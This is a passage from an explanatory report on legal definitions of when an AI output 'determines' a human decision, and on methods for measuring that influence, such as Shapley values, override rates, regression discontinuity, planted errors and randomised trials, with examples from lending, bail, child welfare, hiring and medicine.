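The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by asking how close the outcome came to depending on a factor. Their *degree of responsibility* is

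1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. Here the refusal does not depend on the score as long as the officer is also against the applicant. If one thing changes and O becomes 0, then the score alone decides, so k is 1 and the score's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same steps give the officer's reading 1/2. A factor that passes the ordinary but-for test has k = 0 and a degree of 1, and a factor that is not a cause at all has 0.

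Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result by switching. If the vote is eleven to zero, five others would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

In the table, the flag has a degree of 1 for the 60 applicants whose outcome it changed. For each of the other 210 flagged refusals, the degree is 1/2 if the flag alone would have been enough for refusal and 0 if not. The average over all 270 is therefore between 0.22 and 0.61, but it can't be calculated exactly from the totals alone.

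Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, however, so they are not shares. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014), which restates the theory for legal readers, compares two forest fires. In one, either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start the fire. In the other, the wood is so wet that the fire needs both. The second case is like a bank that refuses a loan only when the score and the officer are both against the applicant, so that R = min(S, O). If either had been favourable, she would have got the loan, so each has a degree of 1 and the two add up to 2. Telling her that "the score was 100% responsible" would therefore not tell her how much the officer mattered.

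The degree of responsibility also depends on how one describes the events. In another example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. If the description records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each child has a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy's degree drops to 0, and Suzy's is either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether one may consider a case in which Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. The same structure appears when an automatic refusal reaches an applicant before an officer, who would also have refused her, opens the file. The officer is in Billy's position, so a bank that cites what the officer would have done is citing something that did not cause the refusal.

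The case is harder if the officer saw the score before she read the payslips. The rule R = max(S, O) treats her reading as independent of the score. But if the score made her read the payslips more harshly, setting S to 0 might also change O, and the applicant might have got the loan. The score would then be a but-for cause of the refusal. Halpern sees an advantage in how the method turns a dispute about causes into a debate about which description of the world is better. That debate is fair when both sides have the same evidence, but here the bank knows when the officer saw the score and the applicant doesn't.

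### Shapley values

Another method does give each factor a share of the result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order. Each factor's share is its marginal contribution, the change in the result when it is added, averaged over all the orders.

The score and the officer's reading each get a share of 1/2, whether either would have been enough for the refusal or the bank needed both. Whichever comes first produces the refusal if either was enough, and whichever comes second produces it if the bank needed both. Each comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half. The shares always add up to the whole outcome, which the degrees of responsibility did not.

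Shapley values add more when there are several factors. Suppose that a bad score is enough for a refusal, and that heavy debts and a short time in the job are enough together but not separately. An applicant has all three against her. The factors can be added in six orders. The score produces the refusal in the four orders where it comes first or second, but in the other two the debts and short employment have already produced it. The score therefore gets 2/3 and the other two factors get 1/6 each. The degree of responsibility would be 1/2 for all three, because changing one other factor is enough to make any of them decisive. Shapley values give the score more weight because it is enough for a refusal by itself, while the other two are enough only together.

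These shares rest on assumptions that a court might not accept. Someone has to say what the decision would have been without a given factor, even for combinations of factors that never occur. The method gives equal weight to every order in which the factors could be considered, although an officer may always see the score first. The result also depends on how one lists the factors. If the bank combines debts and short employment into a single factor called "the officer's assessment", the score's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although nothing about the bank or the applicant has changed. And where the bank needed both the score and the officer's agreement, a share of 1/2 would mislead an applicant who would have got the loan with a better score.

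Lenders already use Shapley values for a different purpose, to divide a credit score among inputs such as income and missed payments. This shows how the software reached its score, but not what the officer did with it.

### *Safeco v. Burr*

In 2007, the US Supreme Court had to choose between definitions of "based on." The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company to notify a consumer when it takes an adverse action "based in whole or in part on" a credit report. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the insurer GEICO used credit scores to assign car insurance applicants to one of its four companies and to a particular rate. GEICO had once notified everyone who did not get its preferred policies. It later began recalculating each placement with a "neutral" score that ignored credit history, and notified only people whom the neutral score would have placed more cheaply. Ajene Edo's placement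 was the same with either score, so GEICO did not notify him, and he sued.

An appeals court held that GEICO owed Edo a notice because he would have paid less with a better credit report. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Souter wrote that in ordinary speech "based on" indicates a but-for relationship, so the report must have been a necessary condition of the higher price. He accepted that the words "in part" could support the opposite reading, but he thought Congress wanted to prompt a challenge only where the consumer would gain by winning it. If a man's driving record is so bad that every insurer would charge him the top rate, an error in his credit report does not raise his price.

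The court then had to decide what GEICO should compare Edo's price with. The government wanted the price he would have paid with the best possible score, but the court chose the price he would have paid with a neutral score. Its main reason was that the neutral score fitted the but-for reading, because it showed whether the credit report had raised his price. The court also worried that the government's rule would produce too many notices. Few people get the best rates, so nearly everyone who bought insurance would receive a notice, and people would learn to ignore them like junk mail. At the hearing, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Top Court Grills Credit Score Challengers* (2007), Justice Breyer had worried about "tens of millions of notices", since perhaps 99% of consumers have a less than perfect rating.

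The court admitted that its rule leaves a gap. For example, a driver might pay $900 with a neutral score and $700 with a correct credit report, but $850 because her report contains an error. The error costs her $150, yet she gets no notice because she still pays less than she would with a neutral score. Justice Stevens, who disagreed with this part of the ruling, added that companies choose their own neutral score, and a company that sets it low will notify hardly anyone. He would have required a notice whenever a company acted against someone after reviewing her report, regardless of what it might have done without the report.

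The worry about junk mail is more convincing for insurance prices than for refusals. Almost every customer pays more than the lowest price, but the officer in the table refuses 29% of applicants, and Stevens's rule would send notices only to them. The argument about what a consumer stands to gain is stronger, but it covers only the current decision. An error in the applicant's credit report that made no difference this time may still lead a lender to refuse her next loan.

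The choice of comparison matters for loans too. "Without the output" could mean that the officer works alone, as in the table, or that the software assessed the applicant and raised no flag. A clean result reassures the officer, who would refuse 40 of the unflagged applicants if she worked alone but refuses only 20 with the software. Suppose a clean result would also have reassured her about a third of the 210 flagged applicants she would have refused alone. Then 130 of the 270 refusals of flagged applicants depended on the flag, instead of 60. The Supreme Court's count would be closer to 60 and the appeals court's closer to 130.

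American courts do not always apply the but-for test. In *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that "based on" means but-for causation. But the law in question required federal personnel decisions to be free from any age discrimination, so the Court held that age need not have changed the final decision. In its example, an employer takes five points off the scores of older candidates for promotion, and a younger candidate with 90 points beats an older one whose score was cut from 85 to 80. The older candidate would have lost anyway, but the employer still broke the law by treating her worse during the selection. She can't claim the promotion, though she can ask a court to stop the practice.

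Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, also contains two standards of causation. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Adopts Dual Causation Standards Under Title VII* reports a ruling against an employee who had won a retaliation claim at trial. The lower court had asked only whether retaliation was a "motivating factor", but the Supreme Court required proof that it was a but-for cause. A legislature could likewise use both definitions for AI-assisted decisions, entitling an applicant to an explanation if the score contributed to the outcome and to a new decision only if the score was necessary for it.

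### Influence before an officer opens the file

These definitions all compare what the officer decided with what she would otherwise have decided. They are hard to apply when software has filtered, ranked or selected the files before they reach her. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale (2021) call this multi-stage profiling in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, which examines how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to it. According to the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law (2020), Binns described three typical roles for such software in a talk on the paper. It can support a person's decision, as a credit score does; triage cases, sending some to a person and handling the rest another way; or consolidate human decisions, for example by combining several interviewers' marks into one result.

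Binns and Veale find five complications. The first is that a person may review most cases while some groups get no review at all. If a bank's officers read 700 of every 1,000 applications and software refuses the other 300, the bank can truthfully say that people review 70% of its cases, even though nobody reviews the 300 that the software refuses. Software can also decide only the approvals, as in ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visa-exempt visitors. Palmiotto (2024) explains in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that under ETIAS rules the system grants an authorisation automatically if its checks find nothing, and passes any match to an official. An official therefore makes every refusal, but sees only people whom the software has already marked as suspect.

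It can also be unclear which step is the decision. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that a recommendation or ranking that leads to a particular result for someone should itself count as a decision. They acknowledge the objection that this would leave the word "solely" with little effect, since almost any human decision that follows a ranking would contain an automated one. Later that year, the CJEU's ruling in *SCHUFA* also took a broad view, treating a score as a decision when others draw strongly on it. It's not clear how far that ruling applies when an employer ranks its own applicants.

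It is also unclear whether a system counts as significant because of what it could do to people or because of what it did to the person asking for an explanation. Software that can only approve an application or pass it on never refuses anyone, so if only the actual effect counts, an applicant whose application was passed on has little to complain about.

The remaining two complications concern the steps before the final one. Automation early in the process can rule out later outcomes, and lawyers who look only at the last step will miss this. The family whose housing application ranked forty-first lost at the ranking stage because the committee read only thirty files, however carefully it read them. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, thinks the focus on the final decision is perhaps the most significant problem, because the earlier steps shape the choices open to whoever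 makes it. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases.

The but-for test is especially hard to apply here because the committee never formed a view of the family's file, so there is no human judgement to compare with the ranking. Without the software, the committee might have read every file, taken them in order of arrival, or drawn lots, and the family's chances differ under each. A measurement taken only at the officer's stage can also miss the effect of earlier filtering. Suppose the 1,000 loan applications in the table were what remained of 1,200 after software had rejected 200. The officer's agreement rate would still be 95% and she would still have changed her mind 80 times, but 200 applicants would have been refused without anyone reading their files.

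Public bodies have relied on this gap. Between 2015 and 2020, as Palmiotto recounts, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials looked harder at those with a higher risk. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But allocation can change outcomes, because an official who looks harder at one group will probably find more grounds to refuse its members. This can happen even if the Home Office described the tool's place in the procedure accurately and no official followed a recommendation. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before any court had ruled on the point.

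Newer tools affect what the official reads. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two that the Home Office has introduced or planned, one to summarise asylum cases and one to search policy documents. Neither recommends a result, but if a summary leaves out the detail on which a claim depends, the official may refuse the claim and sincerely describe the decision as entirely her own.

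### What would count in the table

The table below applies each definition to the officer's 290 refusals, on the assumption that the output only ever moves her towards its advice.

| Meaning of "determined" | Refusals that count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The officer reviewed the output first | 290 | Justice Stevens's reading, which would even include the 20 applicants whom the software had not flagged |
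| Consistent with the outcome | 270 | The software flagged them and she refused them |
| Contributing factor | 60 to 270 | The flag changed 60 outcomes; the rest depend on whether she gave it any weight |
| Necessary | 60 | She would have approved these applicants without the output |
| Largest factor | 0 to 60 | By Shapley values, with the rest of the file as one factor; splitting the file up could raise the number |
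| Sufficient in almost all cases | 270 or 0 | She refused 90% of flagged applicants, which a court may or may not call "almost all" |
| Sufficient whatever the file contained | 0 | She approved 30 flagged applicants |

Under the narrow view, if a court decides that the 90% is enough, all 270 flagged applicants get an explanation, including 210 whom the officer would have refused anyway. Otherwise none of them do, not even the 60 who lost a loan because of the flag. A graded duty would avoid this all-or-nothing result, but the bank would have to know how much weight the officer gave the flag in each of the 270 files. The but-for count of 60 is the most useful to applicants, since those are the people who would have got the loan without the flag. But the bank can't produce that count from its ordinary records, because it would have to know what its officers decide when they don't see the output.

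## Measuring the AI's influence over many decisions

A bank can estimate how often the AI output changed a decision by comparing decisions officers made after seeing it with similar decisions they made without it. Counting how often officers agreed with the AI is the cheapest method, but it involves no such comparison. The most reliable method is to hide the output from officers on randomly chosen files.

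### Agreement and override rates

A bank can quickly calculate its agreement rate, the share of decisions in which an officer followed the AI's output, from its files. The override rate is the share in which an officer departed from the output. Critics of automated decisions often cite these figures, and those from two European systems are striking.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles with different rights to training and other help. Staff could change a person's profile, but they kept the one the software assigned in 99.4% of cases. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers can overrule the score, but officials quoted in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) said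 officers accept it about 95% of the time.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the Spanish figure of 95% to a 2014 study. The auditing organisation Eticas gave the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit it began in 2021. Interior ministry sources told elDiario.es that the audit lacked rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so the 95% describes the earlier system.

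An override rate shows how often a person changed the software's result. Supporters of the narrow view need that rate to detect token review, and 99.4% acceptance is good reason to suspect token review. But the rate doesn't show how often the software changed the outcome. The officer with the 1,000 applications agreed with her software as often as the Spanish police agreed with theirs, although hers changed only 8% of the outcomes.

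Low override rates can have causes other than deference. In Poland, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG, the authorities kept the scoring logic confidential and unemployed people did not know how their circumstances affected their category, so they could hardly point out mistakes to staff. In Spain, the police complete the questionnaire that produces the score. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may let that influence the answers, so some of the 95% may be cases where the score already reflected the officer's own judgment.

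### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for a judgement before and after they see it, and measure how far they move. The *weight of advice* is

(final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement).

Suppose an officer thinks an applicant has a 5% chance of missing several payments. The software estimates 9%, and she settles on 7%. She has moved 2 of the 4 points toward the software's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the software, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its estimate.

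*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which participants gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert, so both groups moved a little less than halfway toward the advice. If the officer starts at 8.5%, sees 9% and settles on 9.5%, the formula gives a weight of 2, which makes no sense as a share. The paper therefore excludes forecasts where the advice was within five units of the participant's own, and limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. A different analysis, which fits one weight to all the forecasts together, gave the human expert's advice a weight of 0.55, with a plausible range from 0.37 to 0.71. A regulator who asked for "the weight" of a score would also have to specify the formula.

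Excluding cases where the advice was close to the initial judgement can also miss some of the AI's influence. If the software's advice matches an officer's judgement and removes her doubts, her judgement hasn't changed, but the advice may be why she didn't ask for another payslip.

Weight of advice is also a poor guide to whether the software changed the outcome. If the bank refuses everyone above 8%, an officer who moves from 5% to 7% approves the loan either way. An officer who starts at 7.5%, sees 9% and gives it the same weight of 0.5 ends at 8.25%, and refuses a loan they would have approved without the software.

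The method also requires the officer to commit to a decision before she sees the score, which few lenders ask for. This may reduce the influence the bank is trying to measure. Barot (2024), in *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which doctors judged cases with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. The quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whatever the label. Barot suggests this may have happened simply because the doctors had no chance to form their own view first.

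### Either side of a cut-off

Many systems turn a score into a recommendation at a fixed cutoff. A system may recommend refusing an applicant with an estimated risk of 8.1% and approving one at 7.9%, although their risks are nearly the same. If officers refuse many more applicants just above the cutoff than just below it, the recommendation is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

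*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares people just above and just below the cut-offs for two risk scores used in Virginia's criminal courts. In the early 2000s, the state began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that judges could keep low-risk offenders out of jail or prison. Defendants who just qualified for that recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. A separate score for sex offenders allowed judges to impose longer sentences above a cut-off, and people just above it received sentences 34% longer than people just below. Judges could ignore both scores, and fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it.

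This comparison requires a firm cut-off and many cases near it, but no experiment. It fails if somebody can push a score across the line. For example, if a clerk leaves out an old conviction so that a sympathetic defendant qualifies, the two groups will differ in more than their scores. The results for people near the line also don't apply to everyone else. The recommendation may entirely determine the outcome for an applicant at 8.1% but make no difference for one at 20% with heavy debts.

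Judges saw a score whether a case fell above or below the cut-off, so the gap in their decisions at the cut-off measures only what the recommendation added. A bank that shows its officers only a percentage, with no cut-off, can't use this method.

### Staggered introduction

A bank that installs software in some branches first can use the others for comparison. Suppose both groups refuse 25% of applicants before the software is installed. The refusal rate then rises to 30% in the branches with the software. In the branches still waiting, it rises to 26%, perhaps because interest rates have gone up. The software's effect is the difference between the two rises, or 4 percentage points.

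The subtraction is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the bank started with its most troubled branches, or gave them new managers in the same month, the 4 points would also include the effects of those differences.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after scoring began. They found that the scores had almost no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, or for how long, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect. The net effect was small despite the sharp difference at the cut-off because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and these changes offset each other.

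Young defendants get worse risk scores because age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. The same comparison shows that after the scores arrived, young defendants' probability of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In simulations, it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation, so the actual rise was roughly a quarter of what full compliance would have produced. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

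### Planted errors

A bank can test its officers more directly by giving them outputs that it knows to be wrong and counting how many they correct. Suppose it adds 59 wrong flags to their normal work, all on applicants whom any careful reader of the payslips would approve, and the officers correct none. If they really corrected 5% of such errors, they would miss any one of them with a probability of 0.95, and all 59 with a probability of

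0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

That is less than 5%, and it would be even smaller if the officers' true correction rate were higher. The bank can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its officers correct fewer than 5% of such errors. With 58 errors the probability would be 0.051, so the bank needs at least 59 to reach this conclusion.

More generally, if officers correct none of n planted errors, the upper limit on their correction rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A small lender that plants only 20 errors could conclude only that its officers correct fewer than 14%. If officers correct one error, a bank needs to plant 93 to reach the same 5% limit.

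The arithmetic assumes that each error has the same chance of correction and that one result doesn't affect the next. If one tired officer handles all 59 errors on a Friday afternoon, the result applies only to her work that afternoon. The test errors must also resemble those the software makes, since officers may spot an absurd flag and miss a plausible one. The bank also has to intercept the decisions before anyone receives an undeserved refusal.

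A missed error does not quite prove influence, because the officer might have made the same mistake alone. To find out, the bank has to have officers review similar files without the wrong flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment of this kind, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops show strong reliance on the suggestions, but they overstate how much the wrong ones reduced accuracy compared with working alone, because correct suggestions presumably helped some readers.

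Some studies use errors that occurred by accident. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave workers on its child-welfare hotline a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. A technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores.

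The workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They also caught many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, against about 30% of the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that the workers could still see the underlying records and had learned the job without a score. They ask whether staff who start after the tool arrives would do as well.

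The 57% has no direct comparison because nobody knows how many of the wrongly flagged reports the workers would have investigated without a flag. Most of the errors the fault caused were also small, which made them harder to notice than an obviously wrong flag but less damaging.

### Hiding the output at random

A randomised trial removes most of these doubts. The bank runs its software on every application but shows officers the output for only half of them, chosen at random. The two groups should then be alike in everything except what the officers saw, apart from random variation. The bank still records the hidden outputs, so it can compare flagged applicants across the two groups.

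Suppose a bank runs such a trial on 2,000 applications that match the earlier example of 1,000, and the groups come out exactly alike.

| | Output hidden | Output shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants refused | 210 of 300 (70%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | +20 points |
| Other applicants refused | 40 of 700 (5.7%) | 20 of 700 (2.9%) | −2.9 points |
| All applicants refused | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 290 of 1,000 (29%) | +4 points |
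| Decisions that match the output | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | +8 points |

The trial gives the refusals without the software, the first row of the earlier table. The refusal rate rises 20 points among the 30% of applicants with a flag, which adds 6 points to the overall rate, and falls about 3 points among the other 70%, which subtracts 2. Together these changes produce the net 4-point rise.

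A flagged applicant's chance of refusal therefore rose by five times the net figure. The net figure is also harder to distinguish from chance. In a trial of this size, random variation alone could put the true net rise anywhere from about 0 to 8 points, compared with 14 to 26 for flagged applicants. An analyst who looked only at the total might conclude that the software had no effect, even though the effect is clear when the groups are separated.

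If the output only moves officers towards its advice, each decision it changes turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the 8-point rise in the last row equals the changed-outcome rate. An agreement rate is not very informative by itself, but the difference between the rates with and without the output is probably the most useful single number a bank could publish about its software.

### The Dane County trial

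Researchers ran a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At an arrested person's first court hearing, a judge decides whether to release them on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and criminal history, scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. Further rules turn the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

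A court clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Judges imposed signature bonds in 705 cases both with and without the scores and recommendation.

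*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the decisions separately for each recommendation. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| | Score hidden | Score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail where the formula recommended it | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| Cash bail where it recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
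| Cash bail in all cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | +5.6 points |

The pattern is the same as at the invented bank, with smaller numbers. Cash bail hardly changed overall, but it rose for people whom the formula marked as risky and seems to have fallen for the rest. The rise is estimated at 8.3 points but could be anything from about 1 to 16, and the 3.4-point fall could be due to chance. The recommendation changed about one outcome in eighteen, assuming it never pushed a judge toward the opposite decision. Judges agreed with the formula in three-quarters of cases when they could see its recommendation and in 70% when they couldn't. Someone who knew only the first figure would have guessed a far larger influence.

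An AI can influence decisions without improving them. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that the formula alone would have done worse because it was too harsh. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026, *Man and Machine*) reviewed the research on such tools in criminal courts and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

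### When the total can't move

The overall investigation rate at the Allegheny hotline barely changed either, staying at about 45% after the county introduced the score. But the rate rose from 58% to 71% for reports whose correct score put them in the mandatory category, and fell for those with low and moderate scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the overall rate was stable because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for.

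In many decisions that matter to people, the number of successful applicants is fixed or nearly fixed. An employer with one vacancy rejects the same number of applicants whatever software it uses, and a housing committee with thirty flats lets thirty flats. A bank with a fixed lending budget is in much the same position. The software's net effect on the number of refusals is zero in these cases, even if it changed every name on the list. A rule that measured influence by whether refusals went up would therefore miss the software's effect in hiring, social housing and anywhere else with a quota. Deployers should instead report what happened to the people the output favoured and to those it counted against, or the rise in agreement.

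### Advice from language models

All of the field studies above concern fixed formulas that produce a score or a category. Many deployers now give their staff recommendations that large language models write in fluent prose, and it seems plausible that people follow these more readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this concern about clinical tools, but its search found no study that tested it directly.

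The strongest evidence for a large influence comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people online to pick three of five candidates to interview for each job, with four minutes per job. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two not. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, giving some a racial bias they had measured in real language models and some an extreme bias.

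Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, they picked mostly white candidates 49% of the time without advice, 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was moderate, their choices closely matched its recommendations, with no significant difference. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to pick mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI strongly favored non-white candidates than when they had no advice.

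These effects are much larger than in Dane County, but the participants' choices were unusually easy to influence. They had no strong reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, so any advice could sway the choice. They were online volunteers with no stake in the result, and they had about a minute for each serious CV. A recruiter who has to work with the person she hires might read more carefully. But many employers have very little time to choose among many similar CVs, and the effects there may be close to those in the experiment.

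Other experiments found little or no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate after chatting with a language model, chatting with a person, or getting no advice. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Many participants with a human adviser suspected it was a machine, but the result was the same among those who believed they were talking to a person. In the forecasting experiment described earlier, participants also gave the personal AI slightly less weight than the human expert.

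The medical evidence is mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so the doctors evidently disregarded much advice that would have helped them. But a test score is another net figure, and could hide helpful and harmful changes that cancelled out. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and that doctors may benefit more when trained to use such tools. These trials used models well behind those now available, and doctors who learn that a model is usually right may follow it more.

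*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that misleading answers from a model affected doctors' diagnoses. Physicians diagnosed a case, saw the model's answer and tried again. When the answer was biased, their second attempt often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. The estimated odds ratio was about 46, with a plausible range from 6 to more than 5,800, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or bad, and participants in the hiring experiment followed advice they thought was poor, so an adviser's influence can't safely be inferred from what people think of its advice.

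Overall, this research does not show that language models influence people more than a score or a human adviser does. The task seems to matter more than the type of adviser. People were easiest to influence when they had little time and no firm view, and harder when they had formed a judgement first or had to spend their own money.

Summaries need different tests because they contain no recommendation for an official to agree with and no number from which to calculate how much weight the official gave the AI. An asylum department could randomly give some officials the summary and others the full file, then compare their decisions. It could also deliberately leave a fact out of a summary and see who notices.

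*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a 2026 trial at ICML, a large machine learning conference, that randomised people instead of cases. The organisers assigned 912 reviewers to a permissive policy on language models and 1,008 to a conservative one. At least one reviewer from each group assessed each of 940 papers, so the two groups' judgements could be compared. A bank could similarly have two officers assess the same application, one with the AI summary and one without. It would pay for two assessments, and officers who volunteer may not be typical of the rest.

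### Averages, individuals and time

A bank's trial may be careful and still give a measure of the AI's influence that is out of date or doesn't fit the person asking, because influence changes with the officer, her workload and her experience with the software. The hotline workers might have noticed fewer wrong scores if they had never learned to do the job without scores. Auditors found that Spanish police raised VioGén's scores even less often when they felt overworked, according to a report carried by the AI Incident Database. Virginia's judges appeared to use their scores less over the years, and some courts responded to them much more than others.

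Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in how people respond over time. They separate several effects, which are easier to follow with invented refusal rates for flagged applicants:

| Officers | Refuse |
|---|---|
| Have never seen the flags | 70% |
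| See them for the first time | 80% |
| Have worked with them for a year | 90% |
| Had them for a year, then lost them | 75% |

The *immediate effect* is the 10-point rise when officers first see the flags. The *habituation effect* is the further 10-point rise after a year of use, which brings the total rise to 20 points. The *skilling effect* is the 5-point difference between officers who no longer have the flags and officers who never had them. It might arise because officers have learned the software's patterns or lost some of their own skill.

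If a bank runs a trial that hides the flag on random files, the same officers decide both kinds of file, so the comparison misses any influence they carry from one file to the next. Experienced officers might refuse 90% of flagged applicants when they see the flag and 75% when it is hidden, so the trial would report an effect of 15 points instead of 20. Imai and colleagues looked for this carry-over in Dane County and found none, but according to Wang and Baiocchi they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

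Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising officers instead. Some always see the output, some never do, and others start or stop at different dates. Comparing the groups shows each effect separately, but the results are less precise, and the bank needs enough officers to fill every group, which a lender with five officers doesn't have.

Always hiding the output on 5% of files is a cheaper way to keep the figures up to date. At 1,000 applications a month, the bank would make 600 decisions a year without the output, about 180 of them on flagged applicants. With a year of data, the bank could estimate the 20-point effect to within about 7 points, although it would miss some carry-over. It could not track the effect month by month, because 15 hidden flags a month are too few. No method will produce a useful figure for a deployer that makes a handful of decisions, such as the employer that made ten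 to fifteen covered decisions a year. A regulator could pool results from employers that use the same product, if their managers use it in similar ways.

Randomly hiding the output also raises a question of fairness. If the software makes decisions better or worse, one group of applicants will receive worse decisions than the other, and the bank doesn't know which group until it runs the trial. Applicants in the hidden group still get a decision by an officer who has read the file, as every applicant did before the bank bought the software.

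The objection that an average reveals little about one person is correct, and averages over smaller groups only partly answer it. A bank can calculate the effect separately for flagged and unflagged applicants, for each range of scores, or for new and experienced officers. In Dane County, the figure for people who received cash bail after the formula recommended it is more informative than the 0.4-point total. If the recommendation only pushed the judge towards cash bail, as is usually assumed, about 16% of these people would have avoided it had the judge not seen the score. A smaller group brings the average closer to one person's circumstances but leaves fewer cases and a wider margin of error.

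The average is enough for some legal purposes. A regulator that wants to know whether a bank's officers follow the score "in almost all cases", or whether the system contributes substantially to decisions, needs evidence of the bank's overall practice. A trial is much better evidence of that than the bank's description of its procedures. It can also help an applicant judge realistically whether contesting the score is worth the trouble. But if 16 of every 100 people in her position got their result because of the score, she still doesn't know whether she is one of them.

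## Showing the AI's influence in a single decision

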